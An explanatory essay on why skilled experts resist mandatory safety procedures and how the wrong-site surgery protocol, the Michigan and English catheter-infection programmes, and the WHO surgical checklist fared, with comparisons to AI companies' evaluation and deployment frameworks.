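# Getting skilled AI practitioners to adopt mandatory safety procedures they think they do not need

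## Why experts doubt standard safety steps

A mandatory safety procedure is a step that everyone doing a task must carry out, regardless of their skill or their opinion of it. Hospitals have asked surgeons, anaesthetists and intensive-care doctors to follow such procedures for more than two decades. Companies that build advanced AI models began publishing their own in 2023. In both fields, the people who must follow the procedures are highly trained, and some think them a waste of time. Implementation researchers, who study how practices come into use (or don't) in ordinary working conditions, have long studied this kind of reluctance in medicine but have only recently begun to study it in AI.

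Wrong-site surgery is an operation on the wrong side, body part or patient. In 2004 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued a Universal Protocol to prevent it. As The Hospitalist describes it, staff check the planned operation against the patient's documents, someone marks the site, and the team takes a time-out just before surgery to consider whether it is about to make a mistake. The team follows these steps even if the surgeon examined the patient's left knee an hour earlier.

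The counterpart in an AI company is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The results inform safety decisions such as the deployment gate, which a model must pass before staff or the public may use it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, staff test whether a new model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and even an engineer who is certain that the model is harmless has to wait for the test. If the model could give such help, it has reached what OpenAI calls the High threshold, and the company commits not to release it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

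### What a clean record can show

A surgeon who finds the time-out before surgery pointless can often cite a long career without one wrong-site operation, but that record is almost no evidence about whether the time-out is useful.

Kwaan, Studdert and Zinner (2006), in *Incidence, patterns, and prevention of wrong-site surgery*, examined nearly 3 million operations from 1985 to 2004 and found one wrong-site case in every 112,994. Suppose a surgeon performs 400 operations a year for 30 years, 12,000 in all, and faces that average risk each time. The chance of never causing a wrong-site operation is

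$$\left(1-\frac{1}{112{,}994}\right)^{12{,}000} \approx e^{-0.106} \approx 0.90$$

At that rate, nine in ten surgeons would retire with a clean record. If the checks take two minutes per operation, each of them would have spent 400 hours on the checks, about ten working weeks, without seeing any benefit.

Kwaan and colleagues judged that the Universal Protocol might have prevented 62% of the cases they reviewed. Cutting the risk by that much would raise a surgeon's chance of a clean career from 90% to 96%. A clean record is therefore almost as likely if the protocol does nothing as if it works, so it should barely change anyone's opinion of the protocol. A whole hospital's record is not much more informative, because the same study estimates that a large hospital would see such an event only once every five to ten years.

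On these figures, teams would have to check about 182,000 operations, which takes some 6,000 hours, to avoid one wrong-site case. A sceptic could reasonably argue that this is too much time, but the argument has to rest on pooled data about harm and the time spent checking, because no individual's career is long enough to supply them.

Both inputs are open to dispute. Two minutes may be too high an estimate. In *Crew resource management and threat and error management improve team communication*, a study of endoscopy teams, the time-out averaged about 56 seconds and never took more than 67, although the full Universal Protocol involves more than a time-out. The event rate matters far more. It is based on 25 cases, according to HealthDay's *Study Finds Wrong-Site Surgery Is Rare*, all from one malpractice insurer's files and excluding spinal operations. *Innovative Technology System to Prevent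 Wrong Site Surgery and Capture Near Misses* cites estimates from 0.09 to 4.5 per 10,000 procedures, a fifty-fold range with Kwaan's figure at the bottom. At the highest rate, our surgeon would expect five wrong-site operations in a career, and a clean record would be rare enough to be informative. Some specialties do seem to have rates well above average. *The 5th anniversary of the "Universal Protocol"* cites a survey in which 25% of 138 neurosurgeons admitted to having cut into the wrong side of a head at some point, though even in that group three in four reported no such experience.

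Rarity also affects attention. Kwaan told The Hospitalist that wrong-site surgery "is so rare that doctors don't focus on it", and David Mayer, who directs a hospital safety institute, said that many surgeons do not believe it can happen to them. Experience is no obvious protection: two thirds of the surgeons who make this error are in their 40s and 50s. (That figure would need a denominator before it showed that experience makes things worse, since surgeons of that age also do a great deal of the operating.)

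A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety for AI models than for surgery, where researchers can at least pool millions of broadly similar operations. OpenAI's framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In April 2025 the company wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If so, years of uneventful releases reflected the limits of those models' capabilities, and an engineer can infer very little from them about a more capable successor.

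### The reasons doctors give

Doubt about the evidence is only one reason people don't follow a rule. *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* (Cabana, Rand and colleagues, 1999) reviewed 76 studies containing 120 surveys of doctors and sorted the obstacles into seven groups. Two concern knowledge, four concern attitude, and the last covers whatever stops a doctor who knows and accepts the rule from following it.

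| Barrier | What it means | Surveys that asked | Doctors reporting it, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of awareness | Does not know the guideline exists | 46 | 1% to 84% |
| Lack of familiarity | Knows of it, but not its content | 31 | 0% to 89% |
| Lack of agreement | Thinks a specific guideline wrong or unsuitable | 33 | 1% to 91% |
| Lack of self-efficacy | Doubts being able to do what it asks | 19 | 1% to 65% |
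| Lack of outcome expectancy | Doubts that doing it will change the result | 8 | 8% to 90% |
| Inertia | Keeps to habit and routine | 14 | 23% to 66% |
| External barriers | Lacks time, staff, reminders or money, or meets patient resistance | 34 | Varies by obstacle |

The ranges are too wide to identify a usual barrier, and 70 of the 120 surveys covered only one type, so the barriers cannot be ranked from the review. Cabana and colleagues concluded that a remedy that works in one place may fail in another where the barrier is different. For example, a reminder system does little to get doctors to follow a guideline they think is wrong.

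Low outcome expectancy involves the same reasoning as the wrong-site calculation. Cabana and colleagues give the example of advising smokers to quit, which may raise the quit rate from 3% to only 5%. That is a large benefit across a country, but a doctor who counsels 100 smokers sees about 95 keep smoking and can't tell which two of the other five quit because of the advice.

Doctors in the surveys objected to guidelines in general more often than to specific ones. When researchers asked about guidelines in general, at least a tenth of doctors objected on 41 of the 43 points raised, with complaints that included "cookbook" medicine and lost autonomy. When researchers asked about specific guidelines, at least a tenth objected on 29 of 47. If experts in an organisation say they dislike "process", it is therefore worth asking which step they mean.

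These surveys covered advice, mostly on prevention and treatment, and recorded what doctors believed was stopping them from following it. The mix of barriers is different for a compulsory step, because a hospital can make sure everyone has heard of the time-out much more easily than it can make them believe in it.

### When the appeal to judgment is sound

The "cookbook" complaint is sometimes correct. A rule fits the cases its authors had in mind, but an expert may be looking at one they did not foresee.

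Marking the site of an operation is close to foolproof for a knee, but less reliable in brain and spine surgery. *Side errors in neurosurgery and human factors training* explains that surgeons usually reach the front of the neck from the right, whichever side they mean to treat, because that is easier for a right-handed operator. A mark at the incision then doesn't show which side to treat. Staff have also sometimes been unsure whether a mark meant "cut here" or "avoid this", according to PSNet's *Wrong-Site, Wrong-Procedure, and Wrong-Patient Surgery* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety website.

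The neurosurgeon's objection is a good one because it is based on a feature of the case that is visible beforehand and defeats the purpose of the step. Other people can check it, and whoever wrote the rule can add an exception or find a better safeguard. The objection is also stronger against a rule that dictates treatment, which can harm a patient it doesn't suit, than against one that only requires people to confirm a fact. Reading the patient's name aloud, for example, doesn't override anyone's judgment. "I don't make that kind of mistake" is a much weaker objection, since people who confuse left and right don't notice themselves doing it.

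### Disagreement, slips and pressure

When people omit a step, they have often forgotten it rather than rejected it. MDedge reports that 36% of physicians do not notify patients of abnormal test results. It attributes this to forgetting and loss of interest, since these doctors do not doubt that patients should be told.

In other cases people know and remember the procedure but are too hurried or too junior to insist on it. Surgical teams in Zhongshan, China, scored 76% on a test of the time-out procedure but carried it out only about 45% of the time. *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams* suggests that hierarchy and workflow are the likely reasons. In a survey of gynaecological teams in *The surgical safety checklist*, gynaecologists most often complained of too many operations to check, while nurses and anaesthetists most often complained of a surgeon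 eager to start.

Each cause needs its own remedy. Evidence may persuade someone who disagrees. Hospitals can guard against slips with a forcing function, a design that physically prevents the next action until the step is complete. With the StartBox system, for example, the surgical team gets the blade only after supplying all the safety information. The system caught 17 near misses in 487 procedures. Neither remedy helps a nurse who notices a missed step but is afraid to speak up. That nurse needs stop authority, the recognised right of a named person, often a junior one, to halt work when a step has been missed.

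### Recorded, done, useful

People who say a procedure "works" often don't distinguish between whether someone recorded the step, whether the team did it, and whether it helped. Hospitals measure these three things in different ways.

Recorded compliance is the share of cases where the paperwork shows a completed procedure. Fidelity is how fully people carry out the procedure as intended, which an observer has to judge by watching them. Box-ticking is high recorded compliance with low fidelity, as when a surgical team routinely records the time-out as complete but mumbles through it while the surgeon adjusts the lights.

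Even a safety check that staff carry out properly can be useless if nobody acts on the result. Observers in a Swedish orthopaedic unit saw teams use the time-out from the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist in 45 of 69 operations. Staff accepted the time-out, and it reminded them of antibiotics they had not yet given. But according to *The application of evidence-based measures to reduce surgical site infections*, staff rarely told the surgeon if the antibiotics were still incomplete when surgery was about to start, and surgeons who were told generally went ahead.

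It is hard to establish whether a safety step helped, especially when the harm is rare. Two years after the Universal Protocol for preventing wrong-site surgery appeared, researchers led by Samuel Seiden found that wrong-site cases had fallen by about one third. Some of that decline could reflect a change that was already under way and would have happened without the protocol. According to PSNet, such cases are so infrequent that it is hard to establish whether any single measure reduces them. Other harms are easier to count. Hospitals track central-line infections, which are bloodstream infections caused by a catheter in a large vein, per 1,000 days of catheter use, so an intensive-care unit can see whether its rate changes.

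Near misses offer a partial solution. *A survey of surgical team members' perceptions of near misses* found that 81% of respondents had encountered surgery planned for the wrong site or side, and it cites an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as actual events. Yet near misses made up only 56% of 427 wrong-site reports in Pennsylvania. If the true ratio is anywhere near 300 to 1, staff were reporting only a small fraction of near misses, so a hospital that wants to learn from them first has to get staff to report them.

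### The procedures AI companies now have

An AI company's safety framework is its written policy on which evaluations it runs and what it must do in response to the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies that have such a framework, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven state an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. That last commitment concerns how thoroughly a company tests, since a half-hearted evaluation can miss a dangerous ability and still produce a record that looks complete.

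At OpenAI, staff run the evaluations, and an internal review group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision, so the reviewers cannot order a stop themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, also requires staff to document why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The company publishes details of a model's evaluations and safeguards in a system card, which other developers call a model card.

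The "cookbook" objection is weaker here than in medicine because expert opinion still counts for a great deal. The tests are compulsory, but OpenAI describes deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence. When it cannot rule out a crossing, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed. An expert who thinks the whole process is unnecessary can bring that opinion into the judgment as well.

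These procedures are changing quickly. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. The company's new monitoring carried a computing overhead of about 20%, which researchers will notice sooner than any benefit. In September, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model needed additional safety measures before launch, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate controls for research, internal use and public release. The same month, the company began letting outside assessors work inside it; OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors can watch how people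 carry out an evaluation, as the Swedish observers did with the time-out.

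## Preventing catheter infections: success in Michigan, a weaker result in England

Central-line infections are far more common than wrong-site operations. In the early 2000s, central lines caused an estimated 80,000 bloodstream infections a year in the United States, leading to as many as 28,000 deaths in intensive care. Precautions that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended could have prevented many of these infections, and every doctor knew some of them, such as hand washing. The hard part was getting busy specialists to take all the precautions every time.

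The best-known attempt is the Keystone ICU project, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Michigan's hospital association launched in October 2003. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports the results. Doctors inserting a central line had to wash their hands, use full sterile barriers (gown, gloves, mask, cap and a large drape), clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, and avoid the femoral vein in the groin if possible. Staff also had to remove any line the patient no longer needed. The researchers picked these five steps from the official recommendations because they expected them to have the largest effect and face the fewest obstacles.

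Each unit appointed at least one doctor and one nurse to lead the work, put all the supplies on one cart, and used a checklist during insertions. Some obstacles, such as missing supplies, had nothing to do with doctors' attitudes. At the launch, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their central-line kits. The researchers wrote to the chief executives with the evidence, and six weeks later 56 hospitals stocked it, 43 of them on the central-line carts.

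The analysis covers 103 of the 108 intensive-care units that agreed to take part, and those 103 had 85% of the state's intensive-care beds. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 0 within three months and stayed there through 18 months of follow-up. The mean rate fell from 7.7 to 2.3 in the first three months, and to 1.4 by months 16 to 18.

A median of 0 sounds like elimination, but it is compatible with a steady trickle of infections. A typical unit had about 150 catheter-days a month, or 450 a quarter. Suppose every unit had a true rate of 1.4 per 1,000 and infections struck independently. The chance of a quarter without any infection would then be

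$$e^{-450 \times 1.4/1000} = e^{-0.63} \approx 0.53$$

More than half of the units would report zero, so the median would be zero too.

The mean has a different problem, because most of its fall probably came from the quarter of units with the highest rates. Before the programme, half of the units had rates of 2.7 or lower and three quarters had rates of 4.8 or lower, so the worst quarter must have averaged more than 20 for the overall mean to reach 7.7. In the researchers' statistical model, which allows for hospital size and teaching status, the overall fall was 66%, smaller than the 82% fall in the raw mean but still large.

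The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the programme's effect from that of anything else that changed over the same period, including any long-term trend in infection rates. Pronovost and colleagues could not randomise because every team wanted the programme and wanted to choose its own starting date. Forty units started so promptly that they had no baseline period, and eight more did not report one, so the baseline comes from 55 units and the later figures from as many as 96.

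The researchers had a good answer to the problem of missing baselines. In the 53 units with unbroken records, infections fell even further, by 85%. The researchers had a weaker answer to the possibility that infections were already falling everywhere. They noted that nobody had observed a similar decline outside Michigan, but they had no data from the Michigan units that did not take part. They also lacked the money to observe insertions, so we don't know how closely staff followed the five steps. And because the units were introducing other safety measures at the same time, including a programme to improve safety culture, the study cannot show which measures caused the fall.

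### Why Michigan's doctors changed

*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) proposes six mechanisms for the programme's success. It calls the popular account, which credits the checklist, a myth, and warns that hospitals that copy only the checklist may see no benefit. Two of the paper's five authors had led the programme, and nobody had done fieldwork while it was running, so the explanation is a reconstruction from the leaders' recollections, the original plan and social theory. It is more reliable on what the programme did than on which parts lowered infections.

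Social pressure led units to join. Joining was voluntary, but a hospital's chief executive had to sign a letter of commitment, and a project leader, usually a nurse manager, had to spend about a tenth of their working time on the project. Forty units responded to a notice in the hospital association's newsletter. Others asked to join as word spread, and once most of a unit's peers were taking part, staying out became awkward. Sociologists call this institutional isomorphism, the tendency of organisations with similar problems to become alike. It can explain why a hospital signed up, but its doctors could still have ignored the project.

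The programme reached those doctors largely through their peers. Hundreds of people dialled in to its weekly coaching calls, and up to 500 attended its residential workshops, which came to include a cocktail hour and T-shirts listing every participating hospital. Over time the participants took over most of the agenda, including how to handle colleagues who refused to go along. Doctors often resist rules from managers, even managers who are doctors themselves, but the advice on these calls came from people who inserted lines or worked beside those who did.

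Many intensive-care clinicians initially regarded infections as a normal part of treating very sick patients. This is the low outcome expectancy that Cabana and colleagues found in their surveys. The programme tried to present infections as a problem that people could solve. At workshops, its leaders told the story of Josie King, an 18-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also showed that infection rates varied widely between units, which suggested that at least some infections in the units with higher rates were avoidable. The leaders were credible because they were intensive-care insiders.

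The supply cart made it easier to insert a line correctly and showed staff that the hospital would spend money on the problem. Each unit could write its own checklist, which gave local experts a say in its form, but the five steps were fixed. Many people handle a central line, so when an infection appears days later, nobody can tell whose lapse caused it. The checklist provided a signed record of each insertion, which let colleagues see whether a particular doctor had followed the steps, even if the patient did not become ill.

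Infection data put pressure on whole units. Every month the units sent in their figures, and each hospital received its own rate alongside anonymous results from the others. The leaders did not publish the rates, but many teams pinned them up in staff rooms, and many units made a ritual of updating a counter of infection-free weeks. A team could see its own rate fall after changing its practice.

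The sixth mechanism was a small set of sanctions, which the leaders rarely used. If a unit failed to send its data, they contacted the hospital's chief executive. If the data still did not arrive, they asked the unit to withdraw, though no hospital ever withdrew.

### How nurses came to stop doctors

The programme's most radical demand was that a nurse watch every insertion, record whether the doctor followed the steps and, except in an emergency, stop the procedure if the doctor missed one. Outside formal training, other professions rarely supervise doctors' work directly, and correcting a doctor in the middle of a procedure can seem like a breach of etiquette. Doctors complained that they might look stupid in front of colleagues, and nurses did not want their "heads bitten off".

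Giving nurses written authority to stop a procedure would not have removed either fear, so programme leaders encouraged senior doctors to ask nurses openly to challenge them. They also told nurses they could say the interruption was for the patient's benefit. According to Dixon-Woods and colleagues, the strong evidence for the five steps made speaking up safer, because nurses could point to an agreed standard instead of pitting their own judgment against the doctor's.

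The leaders also offered nurses support from outside the hospital, telling them to call if a doctor insisted on going ahead without the steps. No nurse did, but some reported on the conference calls that threatening to call had been enough. Some doctors called to complain that the programme was "fomenting revolution among nurses". The leaders replied that they were trying to make sure patients got the best care, and the doctors appeared to accept this.

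This account plausibly explains how junior staff become able to use their right to halt work, but nobody counted the insertions that nurses stopped or the lapses they let pass. The stories come from nurses who joined the calls and were willing to talk, and these were probably not the most timid nurses.

### Matching Michigan

England tried to repeat Michigan's success with a programme called Matching Michigan. The National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, ran it in more than 200 intensive-care units from April 2009 to March 2011. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) compares it with the original programme. The steps were largely the same, but much of the context was different.

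| | Keystone, Michigan | Matching Michigan, England |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | University and state hospital association | Government agency |
| Entry | One cohort | Four groups in sequence |
| Contact between units | Regular calls, with workshops every six months | Two training events per group; calls ended after poor attendance |
| Status of the steps | New to the units as a checklist | Government policy since 2007 |
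| Who counted infections | Infection-control staff independent of the unit | Each unit chose its own method |
| Mean rate per 1,000 catheter-days, start to end | 7.7 to 1.4 | 3.7 to 1.48 |

Matching Michigan succeeded if it is judged as Keystone was, by comparing infection rates before and after. The mean rate in adult units fell by 60%, to almost exactly Michigan's final figure.

The staged entry allowed a tougher test of whether the programme was driving the improvement. Each new group arrived with a rate close to the one the previous group had reached after training, so units outside the programme were improving about as fast as units inside it. If the programme had been responsible, units waiting to join should have stayed near the starting rate until their own training. Infections that patients had acquired outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, were also falling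 at the same pace. The evaluators could not confidently attribute the improvement to the programme.

### Why most English units changed little

While the programme was running, researchers spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of which were taking part, and interviewed 98 staff. They classed one of the 17 as transformed by the programme and five as "boosted", meaning that the programme had reinforced work already under way. It had little impact in the other 11.

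These labels describe how far staff credited the programme for their practices, not how good those practices were, so a "low impact" unit could still be safe. Hand washing was consistently good across the units, and doctors routinely used chlorhexidine, even in the two units outside the programme.

Staff had reasons to see the programme as one more order from above. The government had required hospitals to report infections with the resistant bacterium MRSA since 2001, and in 2006 it gave inspectors new powers over infection control. The catheter steps had already been official policy for two years, and one consultant said that wearing a hat was basically the only difference. On one unit's file, somebody crossed out "Matching Michigan" and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". Another consultant said the programme "was dumped on top of us from above". Its clinical leaders were well qualified, and one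 was a former president of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, but staff were still suspicious of the agency behind the programme.

Compulsion still helped in the boosted units, where local leaders who already wanted change used the national programme to obtain resources and to tell reluctant colleagues that good practice was now compulsory. Low-impact units often had nobody to use the programme this way, because their local leaders were themselves unconvinced.

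The arguments about data began at the first training sessions, where microbiologists disagreed over how to define a catheter infection. The Health Foundation's *Lining Up* (2013), which draws on the same fieldwork, supports their concern. It concluded that units measured infections so inconsistently that comparisons between organisations were unsafe. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that the problem led a multidisciplinary group to set up a national programme in 2011 to standardise surveillance.

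But staff doubted the data selectively. Some units with high rates dismissed the figures as bad data, while some with low rates accepted them as proof that nothing needed to change. Low rates deserved at least as much suspicion, because at the initial English rate of 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, a unit with 150 catheter-days a month would record no infections in about 57% of months even if it improved nothing. Only three of the 17 units displayed their rates where staff could see them, so most units lacked the daily pressure that the data had created in Michigan.

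The checklist often became paperwork. Only eight of the 17 units understood that someone was supposed to use it during the insertion rather than fill it in later for an audit, and only two always used it that way. According to *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*, one purpose of the checklist was to help staff challenge poor practice, which is impossible once the line is in. A junior doctor described putting in lines wearing only gloves because a particular consultant did it that way, and said that a trainee who objected could expect a miserable day. One senior nurse said staff had gone back to ticking boxes because the hospital's executives sent emails chasing missing data.

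The transformed unit was much more like the Michigan units. Earlier attempts at improvement there had failed, and staff were shocked when the new data showed a high infection rate that nobody had suspected. A determined young consultant won over his colleagues and had a senior nurse observe insertions, choosing someone confident enough to interrupt. The consultants let nurses observe them too, so that trainees could see that the rules applied to everybody. The unit's infection rate fell to zero. This is a single case, and the account comes mainly from the people who led the change, but it suggests that the English materials could work when respected local doctors adopted them.

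The researchers visited each unit for a limited period and did not formally audit practice, so they may have missed later changes. Julian Bion, who co-wrote the paper, was also the programme's clinical lead, but he had no access to the raw fieldwork data while the programme was running.

### Did England simply have less to gain?

Bion offered a more favourable explanation for the weak result. He told Infection Control Today that English units were already performing well at the start, with half the infection rate seen in Michigan. On this view, years of government pressure had already achieved most of the improvement, and the programme came too late to add much.

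The starting rates of 3.7 in England and 7.7 in Michigan support him, though they may overstate the gap between typical units, because a few very bad units pulled up Michigan's mean. The larger difficulty is that English rates then fell by 60%, so English units evidently still had a lot of room to improve in 2009. They improved whether or not they had joined yet.

The fieldwork found no relationship between when a unit joined and how it responded. Units that joined later had lower infection rates, so they should have responded less if shrinking room for improvement explained why so many units were indifferent. Seventeen units are too few to settle the matter, but the researchers also saw units that could have benefited and did not. In some of these, good practice depended on which senior staff were on duty.

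A secular trend explains the statistical result better than a lack of room to improve does. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, call this a "rising tide": the public concern that leads to a programme also leads others to improve, so the comparison group catches up. They list Matching Michigan among the likely examples. They consider similar improvement across the whole health system the strongest evidence of a rising tide, and improvement that began before the programme the next strongest. England had signs of both, since infections also fell outside intensive care and later groups had low rates when they joined.

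The main alternative explanation is contamination, in which units waiting to join copy the programme early and so hide its effect. The waiting units were not shielded from the programme's ideas, so some copying probably happened, and the evaluation may have underestimated the programme's effect. Copying is a less convincing explanation for the decline outside intensive care, which the programme did not target.

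A general decline in infections could have made Keystone look effective, just as it could have for Matching Michigan. American central-line infection rates had been falling since about 1990, according to an analysis that Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite. They also cite two later studies with comparison groups, which suggest that Keystone's effect was probably real. In one, deaths in hospital fell in 95 Keystone hospitals relative to 364 others in the region, although deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. The other, a randomised trial outside Michigan, provides more direct evidence. It found that hospitals using the programme reduced infections faster than the underlying trend.

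Chen and colleagues distinguish between two questions that a null result might answer. The first is whether the programme added enough, in that health system at that time, to justify its cost. For England, it probably did not. The second is whether the programme would work in a system that was not already improving, which Matching Michigan cannot show. Its result is therefore not evidence against the five steps, which English units were adopting anyway, or against nurses' authority to stop a procedure, which many of those units never properly tried.

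## The surgical checklist: a trial, a mandate and coached programmes

While English intensive-care units were working through Matching Michigan, operating rooms around the world were adopting the surgical safety checklist, a 19-item list from the World Health Organization (WHO) that the team reads aloud at three points in an operation. In the first large study, deaths fell by almost half after hospitals introduced the checklist, but deaths in Ontario barely changed when the province made it compulsory. Several other programmes combined a checklist with training or coaching, and most reported better results than Ontario's.

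### Three pauses

In its manual for hospitals, WHO (2009) asks for one person, often a nurse, to run the checks. Each pause for checks should take no more than a minute.

| Pause | What the team confirms aloud | What the checks are meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Before anaesthesia, with at least a nurse and the anaesthetist | Patient's identity, operation, site and consent; site marked; anaesthetic machine and drugs checked; blood-oxygen monitor working; allergies; difficult airway; risk of losing over half a litre of blood | Wrong patient or site, faulty equipment, allergic reactions, a blocked airway, heavy bleeding that nobody prepared for |
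| Before the first cut, with the whole team | Names and roles; patient, operation and site again; surgeon's critical steps, expected duration and blood loss; concerns of anaesthetist and nurses; sterile instruments; antibiotics given within the past hour; scans on display | Wrong-site surgery, wound infection, dangers that one person foresees and the others do not |
| Before the patient leaves the room | Name of the operation performed; counts of instruments, sponges and needles; specimen labels; equipment faults; concerns about recovery | Objects left in the body, mislabelled tissue samples, broken equipment going back into use, poor handovers |

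Some of these items check a fact, and others make people talk to each other. The items on blood loss do both. Surgeons don't always tell the anaesthetist how much bleeding to expect, so the checklist raises it twice. The anaesthetist considers it at the first pause, in time to put in extra intravenous lines, and the surgeon gives an estimate at the second. For a routine operation, the surgeon can just say that it is routine and how long it will take.

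In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape, a surgeon for 25 years, defends the checklist's introductions, which may look like the least useful item to a team of experts. They are supposed to make everyone in the room feel responsible. Leape had always expected to operate on the wrong side one day, but never thought that preventing it was anyone else's job. As a young surgeon, he had also used a kind of checklist, writing the steps of unfamiliar operations on a card and memorising them the night before. It hadn't occurred to him to put the card on the wall where the team could see it.

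WHO's manual says that the person running the checklist "can and should" keep the team from moving on until it has dealt with each step. It warns that this may irritate colleagues and advises hospitals to choose the person carefully. WHO also expects some staff to consider the checklist a waste of time, so it advises hospitals to begin with one willing team in one operating room, and to have the heads of surgery, anaesthesia and nursing use the checklist in their own cases. In WHO's pilot study, the sites that started in several rooms at once met the most resistance. The manual allows hospitals to adapt the list, but says they should not drop a step just because it is hard to carry out.

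### The eight-hospital study

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports that pilot, which ran from October 2007 to September 2008 in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. Each hospital picked one to four operating rooms and employed a full-time data collector with no clinical duties. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the checklist and 3,955 after it, all aged 16 or over and having surgery other than heart surgery.

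The hospitals had a good deal of help introducing the checklist. Each had a local investigator leading the work and the backing of its managers. After the first phase, the researchers told each local investigator where the hospital was falling short. They also sent a training video, held a teleconference with each team and visited every site. Staff then introduced the checklist over one week to one month.

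The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11% to 7%. Both changes were statistically significant and remained so when the researchers removed any one hospital from the analysis. The complication rate fell at all eight hospitals.

The figures for deaths are less reliable than they look, because few patients died. Multiplying each hospital's death rate by its number of patients gives about 58 deaths before the checklist and 31 after. Only about 18 of the deaths before and 11 of those after were in the four hospitals in high-income countries. The death rate in those four hospitals fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could easily be chance, although their complication rate fell clearly, from 10.3% to 7.1%. A surgeon in Toronto or London could therefore have accepted the study and still doubted that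 the checklist would prevent deaths in a hospital like their own.

It is also unclear how the checklist produced the improvement. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety measures, including timely antibiotics and a sponge count. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%, but the hospitals that improved their practice were not always those whose patients did better. One high-income hospital carried out all six for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7%. At one of the poorer hospitals, no patient received all six in either period, and the complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%.

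Better timing of antibiotics plausibly explains the poorer hospital's improvement. The share of patients given them at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and most of the complications the hospital avoided were wound infections. The richer hospital's improvement must have come from something else. The new briefings may have helped in ways the six measures didn't cover. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not a data collector was in the room, but that doesn't rule the effect out, because the teams knew they were in a study either way.

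Like Keystone, the study had no control group. The researchers kept it under a year to limit the effect of long-term trends. This was reasonable, but it could not exclude the effect of other improvements that keen local leaders might have made in the same months.

Governments acted without waiting for a stronger study. Britain's National Health Service launched a national programme within weeks of publication, and WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year.

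### Ontario makes it compulsory

Ontario's health ministry required the checklist in every operating room from September 2009, and in July 2010 it introduced public reporting of each hospital's compliance. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used the change as a natural experiment. They asked every surgical hospital in the province when it had started using a checklist. For each hospital, they compared the three-month period ending three months before that date with the one beginning three months after it.

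The analysis covers 101 hospitals, with 109,341 operations before and 106,370 after. Adjusted for differences between patients, the risk of death in hospital or within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

For deaths, the odds ratio was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. When an event is this rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of risks, so the interval can be turned into death rates:

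$$0.71\% \times 0.80 \approx 0.57\% \qquad\qquad 0.71\% \times 1.03 \approx 0.73\%$$

The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of a fifth to a very small rise. A halving like the one in the eight-hospital study would be an odds ratio of about 0.5, which is far outside the interval.

A fall of a fifth would still mean about 600 fewer deaths a year in Ontario, where hospitals were performing roughly 425,000 operations annually. Even the observed fall of 0.06 percentage points, if it was real and the checklist caused it, would mean one death avoided in about 1,700 operations. At three minutes per operation, a team would spend about 83 hours on the checklist for each death avoided, compared with the 6,000 hours calculated earlier for preventing one wrong-site operation. The Ontario study's finding of no significant reduction does not rule out a worthwhile benefit, so a surgeon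 who quotes it as proof that the checklist is useless is claiming more than the study found.

Atul Gawande, a surgeon whose research team helped WHO develop the checklist, argued in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the study was too small to tell whether the 9% reduction in deaths was real. In reporting the study, Urbach and colleagues had already argued that, with more than 200,000 operations, a lack of statistical power could not explain their failure to find the large effects seen before. Both statements are correct. The width of the confidence interval implies that the study had about a four-in-five chance of detecting a true fall of one sixth in deaths, so it was large enough to detect a halving but too small to reliably detect a 9% fall.

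The result for complications is harder for the checklist's supporters to explain. The odds ratio was 0.97, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.03, which rules out a reduction of much more than a tenth. The eight hospitals had reported a reduction of more than a third. Urbach and colleagues may have missed some change because they relied on administrative records, which capture complications less reliably than trained data collectors do and much less reliably than they capture deaths.

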